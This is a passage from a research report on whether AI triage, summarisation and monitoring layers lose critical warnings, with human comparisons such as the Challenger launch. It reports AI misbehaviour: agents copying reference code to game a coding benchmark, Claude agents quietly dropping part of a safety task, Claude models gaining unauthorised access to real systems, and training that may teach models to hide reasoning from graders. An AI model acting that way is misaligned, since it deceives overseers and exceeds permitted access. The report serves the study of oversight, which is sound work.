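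Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases and agreed with the intended answer in 87, so the answer key seems sound. But models may do worse on real reports, which are less tidy than these cases and can be full of abbreviations and half-finished sentences.

### Consumer complaints

No published study seems to measure whether serious consumer complaints reach a reviewer when AI ranks them. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) surveys research on the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The studies it describes identify topics in the complaints, sort them into categories or predict how companies will respond.

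Predicting how a company will respond to a complaint is a poor way to measure how serious the complaint is. Suppose a bank routinely refuses refunds to customers who lost money to a certain kind of fraud. A model trained on the bank's responses would learn to give their complaints low scores, and a test based on the same responses would count those low scores as correct. The bank's past decisions would have the same role as the specialists' screening in the hospital study.

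Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether wording affects how AI handles a complaint. Priest had language models rewrite complaints from the same database in 36 styles, imitating people of different ages, places, education and income, and told the models to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

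Each system's decision about paying money differed between two versions of the same complaint 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed facts that could matter, but decisions still varied among the rewrites in which two independent AI checkers found no such change. Differences between social groups were at most half a percentage point, and all three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style.

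Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the model made a decision. With GPT-4o-mini, this removed most of the gap between education and income groups, but it did not make decisions on individual complaints more stable. If ranking models are similarly sensitive, wording would matter most for complaints near the cutoff, where a small change in score can determine whether anyone reads them. This remains untested, because Priest's systems chose remedies and did not rank complaints.

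### Drug side effects

Researchers have studied AI for reports of drug side effects in more depth, but have mostly asked whether a report is useful or whether the drug caused the harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes models at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They could help predict which reports a safety reviewer would want to see, but did not perform well enough to use without an expert checking the predictions.

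One of those models was trained on whether FDA staff had included a report in a review that led them to recommend changing a drug's label. These training labels also come from past human decisions, so if a reviewer overlooked an important report, the training data would mark it as having no useful information.

*Beyond black boxes*, a 2025 overview, mentions classifiers that pick out "informative" reports with F1 scores above 0.80. An informative report has enough clinical detail, including the timing of events, for someone to judge whether the drug was responsible. Filtering this way is sensible for finding strong evidence, but it could exclude a doctor's hurried note about a rare death, even though the note might be worth a phone call to the doctor.

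The right answer is also hard to determine. Ball and colleagues report that when three FDA experts sorted reports by whether the drug was at least a possible cause, all three agreed on only 61% of them. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) found moderate to substantial agreement between language models and experts on a similar task. They concluded that the models could support preliminary triage but should not decide on their own.

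In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for reports about drugs, vaccines, medical devices and other products. In April the software company ThinkTrends announced that its document-processing AI was running on the platform, which it said was designed to handle millions of reports a year. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*, a review from October 2026, reports that FDA specialists consider AI useful for triaging reports as long as people oversee it and check its quality. There seems to be no published figure for how many serious reports the platform's AI overlooks or ranks too low.

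## Do warnings survive when AI reports on other AI systems?

When AI models vote on an answer, the majority regularly overrules a lone model that is right. Warnings can survive more often when a model summarises an AI system's activity for a reviewer, at least if the model is told to look for harm. In one test, such summaries helped monitors catch more harmful behaviour. But in several real cases that the AI developer Anthropic has disclosed, people found the problem more or less by chance, and sometimes months late.

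### Outvoted two to one

Some medical AI systems imitate a meeting of specialists. Several agents play roles such as radiologist and surgeon, and each gives an opinion. Another model combines the opinions into one answer. This model is a triage layer because the doctor may read only its answer.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six medical multi-agent systems on 14,400 cases made from medical questions, some about scans or tissue samples. An AI auditor followed the agents' exchanges and recorded ten kinds of failure. In 5.11% of cases, at least one agent had the correct answer but the system kept the majority's wrong one. In one of these cases, the radiology agent detected that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. Two other agents judged them normal, and the final answer followed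 those two.

The 5.11% is a share of all cases, including those with no correct minority, so the chance that a correct objector loses must be higher. The loss rate also rose in longer discussions, from under 4% when a system first combined the opinions to 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. Harder cases probably explain part of that rise, since agents that already agree have little reason to hold another round.

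The combining model can also adopt a lone specialist's answer for a bad reason. In a case about a pelvic scan, two specialists stuck to one answer, but the combining model followed the agent labelled "Radiology" without checking its claim against the image. The auditor recorded this kind of deference to a role in 28.76% of cases, far more often than it recorded a correct minority being suppressed.

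A summary can hide conflicting reasoning even when every agent gives the same answer. Three agents chose the same option in a question about cancer but used incompatible rules for staging the lymph nodes. The model that combined their answers described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A doctor reading that summary would have seen three specialists in agreement, with no sign that at least one had used the wrong rule.

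These rates are approximate because the auditor makes mistakes. Medical experts checked 200 verdicts that reported a failure and 200 that reported none. They rejected 48 of the reported failures and found six failures that the auditor had missed.

### How often is the lone objector right?

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lone dissenting model is right, using 1,754 questions from six standard tests of science, mathematics, factual knowledge and common sense. Three models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered each question alone, discussed it for two rounds and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the dissenting model was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

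Following the majority gave the right answer 74.3% of the time. Siding with the lone model exactly when it was right would have raised that to 84.3%. No method of choosing between the two sides could gain more than those ten points, because neither side was right on the remaining 15.7% of questions (about 275).

Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier that decides when to overturn the vote. It uses 22 features of the debate, including whether the lone model held its position, whether it offered new arguments and how often other agents endorsed each side. GPT-4o supplies eight of these by assessing the quality of the reasoning. He et al. compared the classifier with simpler rules.

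| Rule for the 686 split votes | Overturned rightly | Overturned wrongly | Change in accuracy over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the lone model | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| Let GPT-4o read the debate and decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| Perfect judgement | 175 | 0 | +10.0 points |

Minority Sentinel gained accuracy by intervening rarely, and it left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted. The gain of 1.7 points is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each of the six tests using the same results they then used to score the method. The best single cutoff for all six gained 1.1 points.

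The lone objector is therefore usually wrong but often still worth hearing. If an overseer has to accept one side without further evidence, the majority is about three times as likely to be right. But an overseer who can investigate doesn't have to accept either side. Checking the objection in all 686 split votes would turn up a correct one about every four checks, which would be worth the time for brain scans but not for trivia questions.

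The odds also depend on the subject. On a test of common sense, the lone model was right in 47% of split votes, but Minority Sentinel recovered only three of the lone model's 54 correct answers. On grade-school mathematics, it recovered 11 of 16 and made no wrong changes, probably because one agent can point to another's arithmetic mistake. An objection to launching a product seems closer to the common-sense questions, since there may be no single faulty step to point to.

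### Agents that agree in public

Counting votes can understate dissent if agents don't state their own answers. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when a correct minority can persuade a group.

In their model, every agent has a private answer and a public one. When the majority it sees contradicts its private answer, the agent states the majority's answer anyway with probability c, the withholding rate. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Agents that speak their minds may reconsider when they see others disagree. The net correction rate, γ, measures how strongly reconsidering moves them towards the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round of discussion multiplies the number of agents with the right answer by

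1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

The correct minority grows if this number is above 1. That happens only when the withholding rate is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the critical value is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 16% a round if agents withhold their dissent 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% a round and eventually vanishes if they withhold it 70% of the time.

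In experiments with nine language models, discussion improved a group's accuracy less as the withholding rate rose relative to the critical value, as predicted. Telling the agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and made discussion more useful, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. Surprisingly, switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning also made discussion more useful. With reasoning on, agents were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately as well as publicly, and they tended to share only the evidence that supported their own answer.

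Mansuri and colleagues also controlled the withholding rate directly in four models. Forcing agents always to withhold dissent removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them never to withhold it helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so they had no hidden dissent to voice. The "private answer" is only a proxy, taken from a separate question that promised the agent nobody would see its reply. The agents also exchanged short structured messages, so the results might differ in free argument.

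Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for disagreement inside the models themselves. They asked for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The share of agents that gave in was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

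The researchers then translated the models' internal activity into the words the models were close to producing. In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the wrong answer still represented the original country, here Spain, clearly more strongly than an unrelated country. In Llama, the difference was negligible until the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer.

This suggests that a unanimous final vote can overstate agreement. It doesn't show that the agents secretly believed the answer was Madrid, because a model can work out "Spain" from the question while accepting what its peers say. Qwen3.5-4B gave in only 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer, but 89% of the time when the researchers hid that answer. This simpler result may matter more to people who build such panels. A record of what each agent said before the discussion would show an overseer some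 of the dissent that the final vote conceals.

### Summaries of what an AI agent did

An AI agent that operates a computer can leave a record too long for a person to read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic handles this by summarising in stages. A model first condenses each exchange between a user and Claude, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user has been doing. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the exchanges it relies on.

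A reviewer starts with the report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's other exchanges.

Summarising twice could lose a lone warning, as the survival arithmetic predicts, but it can also reveal harm that no single exchange contains. Thousands of clicks on an advertisement from the same account may be fraud even though one click is harmless, and a model that reads one exchange at a time can't detect the pattern. The instructions also cover obvious harm of kinds they don't list, and the system flagged one such kind, attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

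Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original exchanges. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage reports harder to assess. Reviewers checked the original exchanges only when a report looked suspicious, so they would have missed a report that made a harmful user look harmless. The Canadian hospital study had a similar gap, because nobody reread the incidents that specialists had set aside.

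*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether staged summaries improve detection. The researchers gave AI agents 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, and had other models monitor the agents. The monitors caught an average of 77% of the tasks. Summarising in stages improved detection by up to 13%, and the newer of the two monitors tested this way improved more.

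This result counts against the general worry that summaries hide warnings. Low-level actions can be hard to judge on their own. Copying photographs into another folder might be part of a backup or a theft, and a summary of the whole sequence can show which.

The evidence is limited. The comparison covered only two monitors watching one agent, and the largest gain amounts to about five to seven of the 52 tasks. Every task was harmful, so a monitor that called everything malicious would have scored 100%, and the test can't measure how many false alarms the summaries caused. Harm was also the purpose of each run, and no run lasted more than 15 steps, so the harm would be hard to leave out of a summary. A single warning in a long and otherwise ordinary log would be a harder test.

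A small, unreviewed pilot comes closer to that situation. A researcher placed one urgent risk in each of six positive status reports, such as nightly backups still pointing at a database the company had just replaced. One model summarised each report, and a monitoring model then read only the summary and answered whether anything needed urgent attention. When the researcher asked only for a summary, the monitoring model identified the risk 38% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 62% with GPT-4o, both older models. When the researcher also asked the summariser to note anything that needed attention, the rate was about 100% with both. Each figure comes from at most 21 answers, all scored by one person.

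### Behaviour nobody thought to look for

Asking a model to note problems works only if it recognises them. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from a coding test in which an agent looked up the correct solution in the project's history. The model called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report describing the issue.

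Hodoscope, the researchers' tool, leaves the judgement to a person and uses AI only to decide where that person should look first. It breaks the agents' logs into single actions, and a language model describes each one in two lines of about ten words, the first for what the agent did and the second for why. Software then places every action on a map, with similar actions close together. For each group of agents, such as those running the same model, it calculates a score at every point on the map:

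score = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A high score means that one group often does something the others rarely do. The reviewer starts with the high scores, clicks on a few points and reads the original actions.

With this method, the researchers found that models taking the Commit0 coding test could copy the original code from the project's history when they were supposed to rewrite it. After the test's maintainers removed that history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

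Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. They repeated the measurement without the two-line summaries, so the software had to compare the raw text of the actions.

| Coding test | Random order | Hodoscope without summaries | Hodoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench | 91 | 8 | 4 |
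| SWE-bench | 29 | 31 | 3 |

The summaries help because they discard detail. The model's instructions are to leave out file paths, the names of libraries and functions, and the content of any successful output. As a result, two agents searching for a function in different projects get nearly the same two-line summary, and their actions appear close together on the map.

That last omission could hide a warning. If a command succeeds but its output includes a warning that last night's backup failed, the summary should record only the command and its purpose. The full text is still one click away, but a reviewer who opens a dozen of several thousand points will probably never read the warning.

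Hodoscope also relies on repetition, so it is well suited to finding rare behaviour that recurs, but much less suited to finding something that happened once. On SWE-bench, suspicious actions made up only 2% of one model's log, but there were 79 of them, enough to form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a cluster. The tool also needs a comparison group, and it loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often.

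### What AI developers have disclosed

In one experiment at Anthropic, people took three days to find an AI agent's objection to its work. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's August disclosures, describes several Claude agents that shared a notebook while working on a safety research task. One agent objected to part of the task and wrote in the notebook that it would keep refining existing methods but stop looking for new ones. Later agents followed its example. The researchers were mostly watching scores, datasets and summaries, which all looked normal. Someone eventually opened the notebook because progress seemed slow.

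The researchers missed the objection because it was in the notebook, while they were following measures of output. No model had deleted it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), suggests that the process was more at fault than the agents. He argues that if Claude is going to refuse part of a task, it needs to be free to say so openly.

In another case, an AI search missed a critical item. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It then disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic later explained that the scan had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while gathering files for the outside evaluator METR, and it contained a fourth incident. The original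 scan had therefore caught three of the four incidents now known. The true share could be lower, because other incidents may remain undiscovered.

The incidents had also gone unnoticed for a long time before the scan. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office criticises Anthropic for taking roughly three months to detect an incident from April 2026, and points out that the company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident, which the letter does not count, dated from January and took about seven months to find.

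A triage layer that has stopped working can look the same as one with nothing to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month failure. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a setting meant for internal testing turned off both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the records that would have flagged them for review. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the saved conversations. Staff checked 62 of those it flagged and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. How reassuring that is depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed.

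Some warnings may never reach the log, so a summary of it can't include them. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that its training process accidentally exposed models' private reasoning to grading in 0.2% to 5.1% of training episodes for several recent models. This kind of training can teach a model to leave out thoughts that would lower its grade, which could include warnings.

Outsiders have only partial figures on routine monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about how they review their internal agents' logs after the fact. Both test their monitors by planting made-up transcripts of an AI doing something harmful. Anthropic reports how many of these its monitors flag, but not how many get past later filters and reach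 a person. If monitors flagged 95 of 100 planted transcripts and a later filter discarded 40 of those 95, reviewers would see only 55, but the published figure would still be 95%.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

These disclosures cover the logs of AI agents and contain very little about what happens to red-team findings and user reports. To judge whether a lone tester's warning gets through, outsiders would need to know how many warnings arrived, how many a model merged or closed, and how many reached someone who could delay a launch. The monitoring figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published don't cover any of those steps.

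## Do human intermediaries lose less?

Human intermediaries do not reliably lose less. People hesitate to pass on bad news, and groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, managers held back an objection that would probably have stopped the launch. But expert writers summarised medical research more cautiously than several AI models from 2023 to 2025 did.

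### Conclusions without the evidence

In 1958 the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described uncertainty absorption, in which people draw inferences from a body of evidence and then pass on "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself" (quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*).

March and Simon give the example of an office that turns questionnaires into statistical tables. The tables are far easier to use, but a manager who sees only the tables won't know if a driver wrote "brakes failed twice" in a margin. According to March and Simon, the manager can do little to check whether the tables are right, and has to rely on confidence in the people who made them and knowledge of their biases.

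An overseer can learn a colleague's reporting biases more easily than a model's. A hospital director who has worked with a deputy for ten years may know that the deputy plays down complaints about surgeons, and can ask about those directly. Hansen and Borch's team interviewed 182 people in finance, including 45 who applied machine learning in their work. The researchers argue that complex models reduce uncertainty about markets but add a new kind, because even experts can't fully explain how such a model reached its answer.

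An overseer may not know whether a person or a model wrote a summary. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which reviewers misclassified a substantial fraction of the medical abstracts they read, some of them written by an early version of ChatGPT.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people hold back a message just because it is bad. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they designed the experiment to exclude other reasons for silence, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious punishment for delivering the message. Participants learned of an urgent message telling a man called Glen to phone home about either good or bad news. They were more likely to pass it on if they expected the news to please him. Vaswani (2014), a student's account of the results, adds that nearly everyone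 passed on the message once Glen prompted them.

Psychologists call this reluctance the MUM effect, and Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, describes it as a robust finding. It also occurs between strangers. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers pretended to lose postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People who found an important message sent it on more often if the news was good, except in Madrid. This difference disappeared when the message was unimportant, so the reluctance affected the kind of message an overseer most needs to receive.

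The finders weren't risking their careers and would never meet the recipient, so fear of the boss can't be the whole explanation. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment in which 309 participants had good or bad news to give in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to give bad news than good news in every channel, and the pattern was consistent with a private fear of upsetting the recipient. Moving incident reports from conversations to email might therefore not remove the reluctance.

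These experiments used single messages, mostly about someone's private life. They do not show what share of safety warnings managers hold back, so they give no human figure to compare with the 80% survival rate in the earlier example of a three-stage AI layer.

### Groups that discuss what everyone knows

Committees can also lose information without anyone wanting to hide it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good attributes and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad, so A was the best choice given all the information.

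In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members had the same two. The group as a whole still knew all eight good points. The researchers also selected facts to make A's rivals look better. In one version, every member got facts favouring B, and in another, half the members got facts favouring B and half got facts favouring C. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have different information.

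| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial information favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial information favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Any group with partial information could have discovered that A was best if its members had listed what they knew. But A was slightly less popular after discussion than before. Only seven of these 38 groups chose A, and all seven had at least two members who already favoured it before the discussion.

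Stasser and Titus attribute the result partly to probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four group members know will come up 76% of the time, while a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. A chain of AI summaries favours repeated objections for the same reason. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, as the AI agents in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments did.

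Groups can neglect the facts that matter to their decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Stasser and Titus divided A's advantages so evenly that no student had a strong reason to insist on A. The only engineer who knows that a part is about to fail has a much stronger reason to speak up, and might do better than these students.

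### The warning before the Challenger launch

The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch did insist on their objection. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced it almost hour by hour.

Launch approval passed up through four levels. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, was at Level IV. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who supervised the company's work, were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was at Level I.

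Rubber O-rings sealed the booster joints against hot gas, and earlier flights had damaged some of them. In July 1985 Marshall's booster manager, Larry Mulloy, placed a formal restriction on launches because of the damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the restriction or the waivers. The booster project also did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the damage never entered the log that would have alerted Aldrich. The Commission found that as the joint problems grew worse, NASA played them down in briefings and reports to management.

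On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal a gap. At 5:45 p.m. they told Marshall about their concerns by teleconference. At Marshall, Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich, so the objection had weakened before anyone wrote a summary of it.

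At a second teleconference that evening, the engineers presented their data. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Their evidence was incomplete. The most soot had leaked past a seal on the 53°F flight, but there had also been a leak on a flight at 75°F, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify the risk. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice.

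Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the final decision without the engineers. Lund later testified that they had been trying to prove the seals would fail, although normally they had to show that a launch was safe.

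At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall's managers hadn't heard the company's private argument, but they knew it had first recommended against launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, also kept urging them to delay after the call.

Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters and did not mention the O-rings, so the objection stopped between Level III and Level II. Thiokol's managers had withdrawn the recommendation, but Marshall's managers could still have told Aldrich about it.

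At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been resolved. They also showed him the company's signed recommendation to launch. A long technical argument had become a single page with a conclusion, much as March and Simon described. Lucas was outside the chain of launch approval, and he told neither Aldrich nor Moore.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Commission judged it highly unlikely that those in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched. People have an incentive to say this after a disaster, but Hardy's refusal to overrule the company that night makes it easier to believe.

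Mulloy argued in his defence that the launch broke no formal rule about O-ring temperature, and that his level routinely settled problems without telling Aldrich. A layer is useless unless it settles some problems itself, but a rule about what to pass on can miss a danger that its writers didn't foresee. On the morning of the launch, inspectors measured about 8°F (−13°C) on part of one booster and did not report it, because no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

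One disaster can't show how often people lose warnings. Investigators reconstruct cases in which an ignored warning proved right, but rarely those in which a warning got through or turned out to be wrong.

### Expert summaries compared with AI summaries

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* directly compares AI summaries with human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of research abstracts and articles from ten models. For 100 medical articles, they also had summaries by experts at NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarizes new research for doctors.

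They looked for three ways a summary can make a finding sound broader than it was. It might drop the numbers, so that "the drug helped 75% of the participants" becomes "the drug helps patients". It might change the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation. Any of these can remove a caveat that the researcher included on purpose.

The odds that an AI summary contained such a broad claim were 4.85 times the odds for an expert summary (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio suggests. If a quarter of the expert summaries had contained a broad claim, for example, about 62% of the AI summaries would have, or two and a half times as many. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

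The gap depended heavily on the model. The odds of a broad claim were about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo as for the experts, 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times as high for DeepSeek. The comparison with experts included no Claude model, but in the separate test on abstracts, none of the three Claude versions made significantly more broad claims than the original texts.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of newer GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models on five collections of documents. When people scored the summaries, all five models' scores differed significantly from the human writers' on both informativeness and faithfulness to the source. Each model also wrote an abstract of the paper itself, which none could have seen in training, and the paper catalogues the errors. But the scores measure general quality, so they don't show whether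 a person or a model would lose fewer objections.

The comparison also depends on which people the model replaces. Journal Watch employs experts to write careful digests, and few safety offices have such experts. In the Canadian hospital study, the reporters' own severity ratings placed only 41% of severe events in the top 200, about half as many as the best model did.

### Career fears and instructions

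The best argument for replacing a human intermediary with a model is that the model has no career to protect and no customer to please. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. A model summarising the teleconference would have had no such reason to leave out the engineers' recommendation.

A model can still soften a message even though it has no career to protect. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, most anxious messages no longer sounded anxious after the model rewrote them once for a human reader. The cause may be quite different from a person's fear of upsetting someone, but the overseer would receive a similarly reassuring message.

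Models can also follow an instruction to report bad news. In the small pilot with six status reports, they nearly always passed on the urgent risk when asked to note anything that needed attention. People respond to prompting too, as Glen's did.

More general instructions can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, most of the models made more broad claims. They counted how many more summaries than abstracts contained a broad claim. Per 100 abstracts, this excess rose from 45 to 60 with ChatGPT-4o and from 26 to 67 with DeepSeek, but fell from 11 to 4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An overseer who wants to hear about objections should therefore ask for them, not just for accuracy.

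### The same omission everywhere

The main argument against relying on a model is that many offices may use the same one. Suppose five hospitals each receive a report about the same faulty pump, and each has a safety officer with a 20% chance of overlooking it. If the officers' mistakes are independent, all five will overlook the report about once in 3,000 cases. If the hospitals instead share a model that always drops a certain kind of report, and 20% of reports are of that kind, all five will miss the report one time in five. Each hospital misses 20% of reports in both cases, so a test at a single hospital would not reveal the difference.

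Experiments support part of this argument. Trienes and colleagues found that a model mostly chooses the same content each time it summarises a document. Changing models might not help much either, since the DeliberationBank study found that the gap in coverage of unusual opinions hardly varied between them. However, two models with the same average coverage can omit different people's objections. Outputs also vary in other ways, and *Not too long do read* (2025) found extreme variation in the length of very short AI summaries of scientific papers.

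Human mistakes aren't independent either. Safety officers attend the same courses and follow the same rules, and everyone who accepted that O-ring erosion was not an anomaly left it out of the same log. Hansen and Borch describe how shared formulas and models already lead financial firms to interpret information similarly. One advantage of a shared model is that a developer who discovers the omission can correct it for all five hospitals at once.

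People in a human layer also remember what they left out. At 8 a.m. on the day of the launch, Lovingood told Marshall's deputy director that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. That conversation did not stop the launch, but the memories of Lovingood, McDonald and Boisjoly later helped the Commission establish what had happened. When a model drops a nurse's report about a pump, the nurse still remembers writing it but can't tell that the safety officer never saw it.

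## How can an overseer measure what never arrived?

A triage layer's output doesn't show what the layer dropped, so to measure this an overseer has to go back to the raw signals, or put test items into the stream and count how many come out. Lawyers have the most experience with this, because they routinely read a random sample of the documents their software rejected. Sampling works well when important documents are common, but when critical items are very rare, staff may have to read nearly half of the discard pile to learn much.

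### Reading a sample of the discard pile

In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's requests. Collections can run to millions of documents, so law firms use technology-assisted review. People label some documents, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and reviewers work down the list until they find few relevant documents. The documents they never opened are the discard pile, and elusion is the share of that pile that is relevant.

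A safety office can run the same test. Staff draw reports at random from everything the layer discarded, read them and count the critical ones. Three short calculations then give an estimate of recall:

elusion = critical reports in the sample ÷ all reports in the sample

missed reports = elusion × size of the discard pile

recall = critical reports passed on ÷ (critical reports passed on + missed reports)

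Suppose a layer passed on 20 critical reports and discarded 10,000 reports. Staff read 300 of the discarded reports and find nothing critical, so they estimate elusion at zero and recall at 100%. But if 1% of the discarded reports were critical, a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). The 95% upper bound on elusion is therefore about 1%, so the sample can't rule out 100 missed critical reports, which would lower recall to 17% (20 out of 120).

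As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n reports contains no critical ones, the upper bound on their share is about 3 ÷ n. The sample therefore has to grow as critical reports become rarer.

| Critical reports among the 10,000 discarded | Recall if the layer passed on 20 | Reports to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 17% | 295 |
| 20 (0.2%) | 50% | 1,390 |
| 5 (0.05%) | 80% | 4,510 |
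| 1 (0.01%) | 95% | 9,500 |

To show that recall is above 80%, staff would have to read about 4,500 of the 10,000 reports and find nothing critical. Few offices could do that every month, but they could combine smaller monthly samples. Suppose the office reads 300 discarded reports a month for 15 months and never finds a critical one. By then it has read 4,500 of 150,000 discarded reports, and the layer has forwarded 300 critical ones. The upper bound on missed critical reports is then about 100, so recall is at least 75%. This works only if neither the layer nor the kind of reports it receives has changed much over those months.

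Lawyers have sometimes chosen a sample size out of habit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399", which is enough documents to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In a set of a million discarded documents, two percentage points is 20,000 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that people who quote such a margin of error really just mean "a random sample of size 2,400".

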